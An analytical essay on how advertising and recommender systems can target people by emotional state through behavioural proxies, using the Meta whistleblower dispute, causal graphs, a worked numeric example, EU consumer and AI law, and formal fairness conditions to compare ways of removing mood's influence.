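# Removing the influence of emotional state from targeting decisions: adversarial, invariance and causal methods

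## Why deleting mood inputs does not stop mood-based targeting

Mood-based targeting means choosing what to show a person, or when to show it, according to how that person feels at the time. Advertising platforms, recommender systems (the software that picks the next song, video or product) and automated sales agents can all do this, even if nobody planned it. If a company withholds all information about mood from its system, the system still receives a record of how people behave, and people in distress may behave differently. Some stay up browsing, and some delete a photograph they posted an hour ago. A system that learns from behaviour can therefore respond to mood indirectly.

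Fairness and privacy researchers have faced the same problem with traits such as gender and age, and have proposed several remedies. Adversarial representation learning trains the system against another model trained to predict the hidden trait. Invariance constraints require the system's predictions to hold equally well across conditions, such as different seasons or countries. Path-specific causal methods block some of the routes by which a trait influences a decision and leave others open. Following one decision from beginning to end helps show what any of these methods would have to achieve for mood.

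### How a system chooses its targets

A targeting decision is the system's choice of which item, offer or message to show to which user, and when. Timing can matter as much as content. In *The Perfect Match?*, a legal study of consumer data, Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna (2017) warned that a company could use what it knows about consumers to find and exploit their weaknesses. The study's examples include a calculation that beauty products sell best in the morning.

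An advertiser on a large platform can leave the choice of individual users to the platform. In the scheme described in Meta's developer guide *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, the advertiser names a goal and a budget, and the platform bids automatically for the impressions (single showings of an ad) that are worth most for that goal. The goal is often a conversion, meaning a purchase, a sign-up or an accepted offer. The platform therefore needs the probability that a user will convert if shown the ad now, which it gets from a model trained on past impressions. Each training record pairs the data the platform had about the user at the time with a 1 if the user converted and a 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit these ones and zeros as closely as possible. The platform can then multiply the probability by the value of a conversion and show the ad if the result exceeds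 what the slot would otherwise earn. If an accepted offer is worth $10 and the slot would otherwise earn 60 cents, the break-even probability is 6%.

The training data records whether a person converted, but not why. A purchase the buyer is still glad of a month later and one made on a bad night both appear in the data as 1. If distress makes people more likely to accept an offer, any behaviour that correlates with distress helps the model predict conversions, so training gives it weight even if no engineer or advertiser intended to target mood.

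Engineers used to choose many of the model's inputs by hand, which gave reviewers a list to check. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) announced a move from thousands of these inputs to models that learn directly from a person's engagement and conversion events. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), sequence modelling is now a core part of the company's main advertising model. Meta still measures success by conversions, and Meta (2026) credited a newer ranking model on Instagram with 3% more ad conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users. This type of system may have no "mood" or "late-night browsing" column to delete, but if the events carry time stamps, the model can still infer late-night browsing from them.

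### The dispute over Facebook

The best-known public dispute about mood and advertising concerns Facebook (now Meta). On 1 May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page internal document, which BuzzFeed News summarised in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*. According to the document, algorithms could tell from what young people posted and whom they interacted with when they felt "worthless", "insecure", "anxious" or "stressed", and advertisers could reach users as young as 14 when their confidence was low.

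Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), calling the story's premise misleading and saying that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the work to target ads. Facebook conceded that the research had not gone through its review process.

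Sarah Wynn-Williams, the company's director of global public policy until 2017, gave a different account under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers, and that when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, it was a good moment to sell her a beauty product (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). In written answers to the committee, she said she understood that the data included written and deleted posts, photos, comments and private conversations, along with data from brokers (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*). She described the practice as widespread throughout her years at the company.

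Meta denies all this. Before the hearing it repeated that it has no tools for targeting by emotional state (1News, *Kiwi whistleblower accuses Facebook of global failures as Meta fights back*, 2025). Afterwards it called the whistleblower's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed back to its 2017 statement (Bellens, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*, 2025). A week later the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2025), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that internal messages made the 2017 statement look misleading. When a vice-president, Joel Kaplan, asked in one exchange whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or feeling, a senior privacy officer answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."

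That exchange is awkward for Meta, but the executive's inability to rule the practice out does not confirm it. Wynn-Williams worked in policy, and her examples do not document how the ad system ran. She and Meta are still in dispute, now over her right to speak. Ortutay (2026), in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*, reported her lawsuit against the arbitration order that bars her from criticising the company, and Meta's renewed denial of what her book contains. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) covers a separate case, which Meta agreed in August 2026 to settle for up to $17 billion. That case concerned addictive design and children's data, not ads timed to mood.

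A company could truthfully deny having a tool for targeting by emotional state, such as a menu from which an advertiser picks "insecure", even if its ranking model, trained on conversions, had learned that beauty ads do well just after a user deletes a selfie. The published statements and messages don't show whether Meta's models have learned anything like this, and the models could have done so without any employee knowing.

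### Proxies and causal graphs

In Wynn-Williams's account, a deleted selfie is a mood proxy, meaning a recorded behaviour that carries information about emotional state. Researchers can measure how much ordinary behaviour reveals about a trait that a system never received. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) trained a standard film recommender on about a million ratings from 6,040 people, without telling it anyone's gender or age. They then trained a classifier to guess gender from the user representations, the lists of numbers into which the recommender had compressed each person's history. The classifier was right for 77.8% of users, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "male". For age, in seven brackets, it was right for 44.9%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common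 bracket.

These gains are modest, and the figures do not carry over to mood. Gender can influence a person's whole history of ratings, while a mood may influence only one evening's activity. However, an advertising platform holds much more data about a person than their film ratings, which could make mood easier to detect. The experiment does show that a model can still learn a trait that was left out of its inputs.

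A causal graph makes it plain where the trait gets back in. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. Suppose that distress keeps people up browsing, that distress also makes them likelier to accept an offer, and that the system looks at the hour before it decides what to show:

- mood → late-night browsing → targeting decision
- mood → acceptance ← targeting decision

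Late-night browsing is a mediator here, a variable through which mood affects the decision. Mood is also a confounder, or common cause, of late-night browsing and acceptance, so the two rise together although neither causes the other. A mood input adds a direct arrow from mood to the decision. Deleting the input removes only that arrow, so mood still affects the decision through late-night browsing.

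The graph also distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Observing that someone is browsing at 2 a.m. gives some information about their mood. If an experimenter instead decides by coin toss who browses late, the hour gives no information about mood, because the arrow from mood to hour no longer operates. Causal notation writes this intervention as do(hour = night), which means that the experimenter sets the hour to night for a user, whatever the user's mood would have led to.

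### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a platform can show a costly credit offer or a calming playlist. The user is either distressed or calm in each session, and the only feature the platform logs is whether they are browsing late at night.

| | Distressed sessions | Calm sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sessions | 30% | 70% |
| Browsing late at night | 80% | 20% |
| Would accept the credit offer | 12% | 4% |
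| Would accept the playlist | 50% | 20% |

The platform shows the credit offer when it predicts at least a 6% chance that the user will accept it, and the playlist when it predicts at least a 30% chance. Among users in the same mood, the hour makes no difference to acceptance, so a calm user at 2 a.m. is as likely to accept the credit offer as a calm user at noon.

While the system has the mood input, it shows the credit offer to every distressed user, because their 12% acceptance rate is above the threshold, and to no calm user, because their 4% rate is below it. The company then deletes the mood input. Of 1,000 sessions, 300 are distressed and 700 calm. The 380 late-night sessions consist of 240 distressed and 140 calm. If all 380 users saw the offer, 12% of the 240 and 4% of the 140 would accept, for 34.4 acceptances, or 9.1%. The other 620 sessions consist of 60 distressed and 560 calm,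 and the same calculation gives 29.6 acceptances, or 4.8%. A well-trained model learns these two rates from the log alone. It shows the offer late at night and withholds it at other times, so the offer reaches 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones.

After deletion, 60 distressed users who browse by day no longer get the offer. But a distressed user is still four times as likely to get it as a calm one, and 140 calm users now receive a costly offer that the mood-aware system would not have shown them. The platform has little reason to notice a change in sales, because expected acceptances fall only from 36 to about 34, though it needs 80 more showings to get them.

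In this example, a company that targets users by time of day is still using their mood, because the hour helps predict acceptance only as a sign of mood. If the experimenter's coin sets the hour, 30% of users in both the night and day groups are distressed, as in the population at large. Acceptance is then 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4% = 6.4% in both groups, and the observed gap between 9.1% and 4.8% disappears. Real data would be less clean, since the hour is also related to shift work, age and tiredness.

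Deleting the hour as well would not protect anyone in this case. With no features left, the model predicts 6.4% for everybody, which is above the threshold, so all 1,000 users get the credit offer. It is also unclear where to stop deleting, because signals that may look harmless alone can reveal more about mood together. A late-night session is distressed with probability 63%. If the log also held deleted posts, and these followed the same 80% and 20% pattern independently of the hour given mood, a session with both signs would be distressed with probability 87%. Deleting every behavioural signal would leave a recommender with very little to base its recommendations on.

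Resheff and colleagues proved that a recommender's predictions must leak information about a hidden trait if they are informative enough about the outcome, which is a narrower result than their claim that any meaningful recommender must leak. Let v be the outcome, v̂ the system's prediction of it, and d the trait. Write I for the information that two variables share and H(v | d) for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the trait is known. They proved that if I(v; v̂) > H(v | d), then I(v̂; d) > 0. If the prediction and the trait shared no information under that condition, they would together explain more uncertainty about the outcome than there is.

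The condition is very demanding, as the credit offer shows. Uncertainty about whether a user would accept is 0.343 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and knowing the user's mood reduces it only to 0.328. The theorem would therefore apply only to a predictor that removed about 96% of the uncertainty about acceptance. The hour removes 0.005 bits, far too little for the theorem to apply, but the model still directs the offer to four in five distressed users. This kind of leakage can occur even with a weak predictor, as long as a trait matters to the outcome, a behaviour goes with the trait, and the threshold falls in the wrong place.

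Doing better than deletion is hard for two reasons. The first is that mood is unlabelled. The table above shows how many sessions are distressed and how many of those happen at night, but a real log records only the hour and the outcome. Nobody at the platform could calculate the 80% and the 20%, and a company that has deleted whatever mood data it had has also lost its means of checking.

The other difficulty is that mood is confounded with taste. With mood deleted, the model predicts that 38.9% of late-night users and 22.9% of daytime users will accept the playlist, so it shows the playlist only at night. The playlist then reaches 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones, the same users who see the credit offer. Many of them may be getting the music they want. Mood and taste can also share a cause. A new baby brings broken nights, low spirits and an interest in quiet songs, and that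 interest may well outlast the low spirits. The log shows only that someone is awake at 2 a.m. and likely to press play. A method that removes everything associated with distress will also remove some of the liking for quiet songs.

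## Mood-dependent preference and exploitable vulnerability

A new parent who plays quiet songs at 2 a.m. and a borrower who takes expensive credit at the same hour may feel equally low. Many people would want a recommender to respond to the parent's mood but not to the borrower's. That wish depends on distinguishing two effects of mood on behaviour. A legitimate mood-dependent preference is a want that comes with a mood and that the person still endorses after the mood has passed. An exploitable emotional vulnerability is a mood-induced weakening of judgement or self-control that makes a person accept what they would otherwise refuse.

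A case can fit both definitions or neither, because one concerns what the person thinks later and the other concerns how they decided. Both apply if someone at a low point signs up for counselling they would normally refuse and is grateful for years. Someone in high spirits might also buy a hat with a clear head and think it a waste the next morning, which fits neither definition.

Most people would probably accept sad music for a sad listener, books on grief for a widower, and a crisis line for a user who seems distressed. They would probably object to a free bet for a gambler who has just lost, or a beauty advert for a girl who has just deleted a selfie. Finding a rule that sorts the cases this way is much harder than judging each one.

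### The case for responding to mood

Some researchers deliberately build recommenders that use a person's emotional state as well as their history, and *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on them. The case for these systems is that what people want changes with their mood. Someone may prefer relaxing music after a stressful day, or an upbeat film to cheer themselves up, and a lonely person may look for a moving book or a supportive online community. A system that ignores mood offers these people whatever suits them on an average day. In the running example, a platform that knew nothing about its users would predict that 29% of them would accept the playlist. This is just under its 30% threshold, so it would show the playlist to nobody, although half of the distressed users would have accepted it.

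Following the psychologist Klaus Scherer, Hasan and Bunescu distinguish moods from attitudes, which are stable likings. A person whose attitude is a lifelong taste for quiet songs loses little if the system ignores tonight's mood, because it can already learn that taste from their history. Mood-awareness matters most to people who want something different tonight from what they usually want, and the system has the least past behaviour to go on for them.

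The evidence that users end up better off is more persuasive in education than in online shopping. For shopping, Hasan and Bunescu list engagement, satisfaction and possibly higher purchase intent as benefits of matching products to emotions, but purchase intent also rises when a shop catches a customer at a weak moment. For education, they cite a study by Santos and colleagues, which found that responding to students' emotions can improve learning. A teacher can measure learning separately from whether the student accepted the material, but a shop that counts purchases has no comparable measure of whether the customer benefited.

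Critics reply that clicks don't show whether people wanted what they clicked on or gave in to a momentary impulse. The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a viewer who stops for twelve seconds at an eye-catching video. The viewer may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, be watching out of hatred, or have looked up to talk to a spouse. A recommender that records only the twelve seconds will treat all of these alike and send more of the same. Brown traces the argument to the economist Amartya Sen, who held in the 1970s that actions alone do not reveal preferences. Someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

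Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan formalized this worry in a model of inconsistent preferences. Their user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Either may decide whether to keep scrolling, but only the reflective side's enjoyment counts as a benefit. A long session can then mean that the content is valuable or that users find it hard to stop. Even a platform that aimed only to benefit its users would make mistakes if it could measure only engagement.

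None of this shows that mood-aware recommendation is bad for people, but it does mean that its defenders cannot justify it by engagement. Anyone who wants to keep mood-based playlists but drop mood-based credit offers needs another criterion to distinguish them.

### Endorsement after the mood has passed

An obvious possible test for telling a mood-dependent preference from an exploitable vulnerability is to ask the person later. Brown draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people have spontaneously, and second-order desires, which are about what they want to want. On this view, a person who acts on a desire they do not endorse is in one sense not being themselves. A sad listener usually doesn't regret having played sad songs the next day, while someone who borrowed at a high rate to feel better may well regret it. The test also allows the same late-night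 purchase to be a treat for one buyer and a lapse for another, without an outsider having to decide which it should have been.

There is some evidence that people's considered views differ from what they do in the moment. Brown describes an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The experiment was about phone use in general, not mood, but it suggests that a platform could ask users for endorsement in advance, while they are calm, as well as afterwards.

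A lucky win is one counterexample. Suppose the gambler takes the free bet in a rage at his losses and wins. The next morning he is delighted and would do it again. The bookmaker still timed the offer to reach him when he was least able to refuse, and would have made the same offer if he had been about to lose. His later approval owes more to winning than to how he came to place the bet.

A deeper problem is that the system may have shaped the feelings the person later relies on to judge. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, use the term affective self-alienation for cases where someone's emotional responses gradually come to reflect a system's influence instead of their own history. The new responses can feel authentic. Because emotions guide what people notice, the person may be unable to see what they have stopped caring about. A girl who has learned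 from her feed to inspect her face for flaws might endorse every cream she bought. Ifländer and colleagues therefore count such effects as harm whether or not the person recognises them.

A drawback of that answer is that somebody other than the user must decide which of the user's feelings are genuine. It also has to account for welcome influence. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A recommender helped to change what she endorsed, and Brown regards this as self-discovery. We need a standard that does not depend on users' own reports to call the girl's case alienation and House's case discovery, because both might say that they had found out who they really were.

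It is also unclear why a person's calm judgment should override the preferences they had while distressed. A widower who has recovered may find his books on grief mawkish and wonder why he bought so many. He could be right that he bought too many, but it does not follow that the bookshop took advantage of him.

### What the person wants, or how well they judge

Another approach looks at the moment of decision. Mood can change what a person wants without impairing their judgement, as when a sad listener chooses a sad song and gets what he expected. It can also impair judgement, as when a distressed borrower thinks about the relief of having cash and barely looks at the interest rate. A system could respond to changes in wants but not to failures of judgement. One way to apply this would be to ask whether the person would still accept after seeing the full cost and waiting an hour. Unlike later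 endorsement, this test handles the lucky gambler correctly, because it doesn't depend on whether he wins.

The beauty advert is the best counterexample. The girl who has deleted her selfie may understand exactly what the cream costs and what it does. Her low mood has made her want to look different, and she might still want that an hour later. On this criterion, the advertiser has only responded to a preference. Yet Wynn-Williams presented this example to the US Senate as a clear abuse, and most listeners would agree with her. The advert seems wrong because of where the want came from and what encouraging it does to her, and neither involves a mistake in reasoning.

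Wanting and judging are also hard to separate cleanly. Ifländer and colleagues argue that emotions are part of how people form values and make sense of the world, not simply noise in an otherwise rational mind. Grief may let the widower see the worth of a book he would once have passed over. If so, his calm judgement before the loss was the poorer one, and a system that treated it as the standard would favour the worse judgement. The criterion still works when a mood makes someone ignore a number that everyone agrees is relevant, such as an interest rate. It works much less well for music, books or anything else whose value lies largely in how it makes a person feel.

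### Who gains

Exploitation usually means that one party profits at another's expense. A bookmaker earns money when gamblers chase their losses, while a platform earns little or nothing by showing a crisis line. This criterion is useful in practice because a company can check its accounts to see who profited, without asking anyone how they felt.

But sellers gain from almost every sale, including the sale of a book that the widower treasures. A stricter version would rule out only cases where the seller earns more because the customer is in distress. That excludes the free bet, but also the bookshop's sale, since few people buy books on grief when all is well. The important difference is that the widower is better off with his book, while the gambler is on average worse off with his bet. Judging this requires a view of what is good for each of them, which the accounts do not contain. Harm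 can also occur without much profit, since a recommender could fill an unhappy teenager's feed with material about self-harm that earned the platform almost nothing.

A seller's gain may work better as a reason to look more closely. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act takes roughly this approach to shopping agents, which are software that concludes contracts for a consumer. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an agent must disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest with the merchant, and get the consumer's confirmation. The rule does not assume that a paid recommendation is a bad one. However, a confirmation screen may do less for somebody in distress, because they would be confirming in the same emotional state that caused the concern.

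### Whether the influence is hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of online manipulation Brown summarises, treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Their examples include the leaked Facebook document about insecure teenagers. They argue that such influence keeps people from forming decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own. One way to apply the idea is to imagine the reason for an offer printed on it. The girl would probably be put off the cream if she read "You are seeing this because you just deleted a photo of yourself", whereas few people would be put off a playlist by "You often play quiet music in the evening".

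The free bet is again a counterexample. A bookmaker could write, "You lost $200 tonight, so here is $20 to win it back." The gambler knows why the offer has come, and it works on him because the loss is fresh. Conversely, a crisis line may appear after a classifier has flagged someone's messages without their knowledge. That influence is hidden, but few people would call it manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require manipulation to exploit a vulnerability as well as be hidden. But someone still has to decide which mood-driven choices come from a vulnerability, which was the original problem.

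Their account is also hard to apply when a system has learned to respond to mood by itself. Brown recalls that in 2018 Black Netflix users reported that the service kept suggesting films with several Black characters, which he treats as an unintended effect of optimising for engagement. If a model came to favour distressed users in the same way, whether that was manipulation would depend on whether manipulation requires intent, though the answer would make little difference to the person who took out the loan.

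Concealing why content was recommended can do harm even if nobody exploits anyone. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Unaware of the reason, she concludes that she must behave like one and distances herself from her relatives. Someone whose feed turns gloomy could draw an equally mistaken conclusion about their own mental health. Brown proposes recommenders that show why they chose each item, which would help with such mistakes but would not protect the gambler, who already has an explanation.

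### Regret, returns and cancellations

A company may prefer a criterion that it can calculate, and measured regret puts the endorsement criterion in a form that a model can learn from. Refunds, returned goods, cancelled subscriptions and answers to a question such as "Are you glad you bought this?" asked a few weeks later all give some information about whether buyers endorse their purchases. If people who buy at night cancel much more often than people who buy the same thing by day, that is some reason to suspect lapses.

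Using return and cancellation rates to measure regret has the weaknesses of that criterion and several more. A gambler cannot return a lost bet, so the return rate for bets is zero however much people regret them. People return many shoes simply because they do not fit. A company can also lower its cancellation rate by making it harder to cancel, or by aiming its offers at people who regret their purchases but never act on it. Helberger and colleagues noted in 2017 that companies could predict which consumers were likely to cancel a subscription, and the same prediction also identifies those who are unlikely to cancel.

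Asking people directly avoids some of this, but not everyone answers. Brown cites research by Jonathan Stray and colleagues finding that many users see no value in using the controls platforms already provide, and they may see no value in surveys either. Those who feel most ashamed of a purchase may be the least willing to discuss it. Timing also affects the answers, since someone who is still in a low mood when asked may regret everything, including things they will later be glad of. A company could correct for that by comparing people in different moods, but it would need to know their moods to do so.

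### Where EU law draws the line

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The prohibition applies if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Emotional state is not on the list. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 extend the last category to some temporary situations, such as unemployment or over-indebtedness, but not to states that anyone may go through, such as loneliness. The list covers the 13-year-old with the deleted selfie because of her age and may cover an over-indebted gambler because of his debts, but it does not cover a solvent adult who is temporarily distressed.

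A neighbouring part of the article might protect such an adult, because it prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques regardless of the target's circumstances. It too requires significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, and the person must have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The wording covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, but "purposefully manipulative" is an awkward description of a ranking model that nobody designed to respond to mood.

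Consumer law comes closer to covering passing emotional states. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, one factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This is the judgement criterion with two added conditions. The circumstance must be grave, so a bereavement would probably qualify but boredom would not, and the trader must be aware of it. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives an example close to the selfie case, of a trader who learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertising.

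The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It keeps the directive's substance and adds rules on, among other things, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Under the general test, as described in Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. If the practice is likely to affect mainly a particularly vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability, it is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. Vulnerability due to personal circumstances counts. A regulator could argue that a lender whose advertising is concentrated around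 2 a.m. should have foreseen that it would reach vulnerable people.

The proposal's specific rule on personalised advertising is narrower. In 2025 the Commission consulted on targeting that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" (Lewis Silkin, 2025). According to Legal 500, the rule it then proposed would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the targeting uses special categories of personal data, a legal class that includes health data. The rule would not apply to online platforms already subject to the relevant part of the Digital Services Act. It does not name targeting based on an adult's low mood, inferred from the time of day, so such targeting would mostly fall under the general test.

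The proposal has a broader rule for personalised prices. It would prohibit prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or is vulnerable because of age, credulity, disability or personal circumstances. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. In *The Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing for technology companies, techUK uses the directive's old wording to describe the rule, referring to a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, and complains that the Commission has not clarified how far the rule extends.

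Knowledge is therefore central to the pricing rule. It is unclear whether even the 87% probability of distress in the running example, for a late-night session with a deleted post, amounts to reasonable certainty, but a company that never records or estimates mood can say that it knew nothing. The rule could thus leave a company that avoids measuring mood in a safer legal position than one that measures it to protect people.

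The proposal may still change, because the member states and the European Parliament have yet to give their views, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, and breaches could bring fines of up to 6% of global turnover, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Social Democrats in the Parliament want recommendations without personalisation to be the default, which would stop both the late-night credit offer and the late-night playlist. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, objected before the proposal came out that the EU already has a mature framework for vulnerability. That is largely true for children and sensitive data, but much less so for an adult whose only vulnerability is a passing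 mood. The consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough from personalised prices and AI agents.

### Putting the judgement into a usable form

The distinction between a preference and a vulnerability is partly a matter of fact. For example, a company may learn whether borrowers regret a loan if it asks them a month later, but it can't learn this from browsing data alone.

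The rest is a value judgement. Someone has to decide whether the lucky gambler's satisfaction counts, whether a taste that a feed has shaped is the person's own, and when a want is harmful enough to ignore. Two companies with the same data, including the same answers about regret, could reasonably decide differently. An adversary, an invariance constraint or a causal graph cannot make these decisions, so people have to supply them to whichever method they use.

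The simplest way to separate mood-dependent preference from exploitable vulnerability is to label items. A company or regulator lists the products and messages for which mood must not matter, such as loans, bets and cosmetics, and leaves out music, books and crisis lines. Platforms already do something similar for quality. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula that adds points for predicted likes, comments, shares and viewing time, then subtracts ten times the probability that an item is clickbait and seven times the probability that it is low-quality news, using categories and weights that somebody chose. Writing a list of labels requires no knowledge of any user's mood, but the list treats each item the same way at all times. A beauty advert that is harmless in the morning may be harmful just after a user deletes a selfie. Labels also miss harm that builds up. Ifländer and colleagues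 point out that a teenager whose feed drifts towards self-harm may suffer from the accumulation even if no single recommendation would have done the damage.

Reported regret lets a company judge an offer by its effect on each user. The company trains the model to predict whether the buyer will still endorse a purchase a month later, and counts the purchase as a success only if they do. The model can then rate the same loan as a good offer for one person and a bad one for another. People still have to choose what to ask, how long to wait and what to assume about buyers who do not reply. Averaging over many users removes some of the effect of luck, since gamblers lose on average and the losers' regret would probably outweigh the winners' delight. Averaging does not correct for feelings that the system itself has shaped, because those push many people's answers in the same direction.

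The judgement can also be marked on a causal graph. Someone draws the paths by which mood leads to an acceptance, then allows the one through a wish for quiet music and blocks the one through weakened self-control. This method fits the distinction most closely, because both paths can lead to the same purchase but only one is objectionable. It also requires the most knowledge, because the platform logs neither the wish nor the loss of self-control.

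## What it means for a decision not to depend on mood

A company's promise that its credit offers do not depend on mood can mean at least five different things. A system can satisfy one meaning while violating another, so each needs an exact definition.

In the formulas below, M is the user's mood and X is the system's record of the session. The outcome Y is 1 if the user would accept the offer and 0 if not. The decision D = f(X) is 1 if the system shows the offer. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

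- No mood input: D = f(X), where X does not contain M. The system never receives the mood.
- Independence: P(D = 1 | M = distressed) = P(D = 1 | M = calm), or D ⊥ M for short. The offer reaches the same share of distressed and calm users.
- Independence given the outcome: P(D = 1 | M = distressed, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | M = calm, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, or D ⊥ M | Y. Among users who would accept, the offer reaches the same share in both moods, and likewise among users who would refuse.
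- Counterfactual invariance: f(X(distressed)) = f(X(calm)) for every session. X(m) is the record there would have been if the user's mood had been m and everything that mood does not affect had stayed the same. No user would have got a different decision in the other mood.
- No effect along forbidden routes: f(A, B(distressed)) = f(A, B(calm)). B is the part of the record that mood influences along forbidden routes, and A is the rest, held at its actual value. Mood may change the decision through A but not through B.

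Fairness researchers use the same conditions for traits such as race and gender. Leaving the trait out is called fairness through unawareness, independence is demographic parity, and independence given the outcome is equalized odds. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced this condition and a path-dependent version of it. Its formula compares the probabilities of each prediction, given what is known about the person. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) showed that this is equivalent to comparing the predictions themselves when the prediction is a fixed function of the record.

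Kusner and colleagues explained the path-dependent version with a case adapted from admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply for more competitive courses. An effect of gender on admission through the choice of course is acceptable if that choice is the applicant's own, but a direct effect is not. Plain counterfactual fairness prohibits both effects. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) includes a proof that, without confounding, plain counterfactual fairness would require equal admission rates for men and women.

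### Cases that separate the conditions

The table applies the five conditions to six rules in the running example. For the credit offer, every route from mood to the decision is forbidden. For the playlist, only the route through a wish for quiet music is allowed.

| Rule | No mood input | Independence | Independence given the outcome | Counterfactual invariance | No forbidden effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
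| Credit offer late at night | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Credit offer to exactly those who would accept | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Credit offer to users with a bill due | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Playlist to new parents | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Playlist after a search for quiet songs | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Playlist by session length, corrected for mood | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

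The late-night rule still reaches 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones. The gap is the same among users who would accept and those who would refuse because, within each mood, the hour is unrelated to whether a user would accept.

Adding mood as an input to a system can remove its influence on the system's decisions. Suppose that distress lengthens every session by exactly 30 minutes, and that session length otherwise reflects the user's interest in music, which is unrelated to mood. Without the mood input, the system counts the extra half-hour as interest, but with it, the system can subtract the 30 minutes and make the decision it would have made if the user had been calm.

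Kusner and colleagues proved this for a linear model of car insurance. Drivers of one race (A) buy more red cars but are no more aggressive, and only aggressiveness (U) causes accidents. Colour is X = αA + βU and accidents are Y = γU. The prediction from a regression on colour alone changes with race. Adding race to the regression gives the prediction (γ/β)(X − αA), which equals γU and so does not depend on race.

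If the platform could foresee exactly who would accept credit and showed the offer only to them, the offer would reach 12% of distressed users and 4% of calm ones. This satisfies independence given the outcome, because in either mood everyone who would accept gets the offer and nobody else does. But if mood alone explains the gap, at least 8% of users get the offer only when they are distressed. Under this criterion, a user's willingness to accept is enough to justify the offer even if distress produced that willingness, so the criterion gives little protection against the exploitation of vulnerable users.

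Conversely, a decision that mood does not affect can still violate independence given the outcome. Suppose half of the users in each mood have a bill due, and that a bill raises acceptance of credit from 9% to 15% among distressed users and from 1% to 7% among calm ones. A platform that logged only whether a bill was due would predict 9.4% acceptance for users with a bill and 3.4% for those without, so it would show the offer only to users with a bill. Mood affects neither the bill nor the decision. But among users who would accept, 62.5% of the distressed and 87.5% of the calm have a bill due and would see the offer.

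A rule that ignores mood can also violate plain independence. Suppose new parents account for 20% of distressed sessions and 5% of calm ones. A playlist for new parents then reaches distressed users four times as often as calm ones, although changing a parent's mood would not change whether they get it. Under the search rule, mood does change the decision. If 60% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones search for quiet songs, many users get the playlist only because they are distressed, but their mood affects the decision through their wish for quiet songs, which the company has decided to respect.

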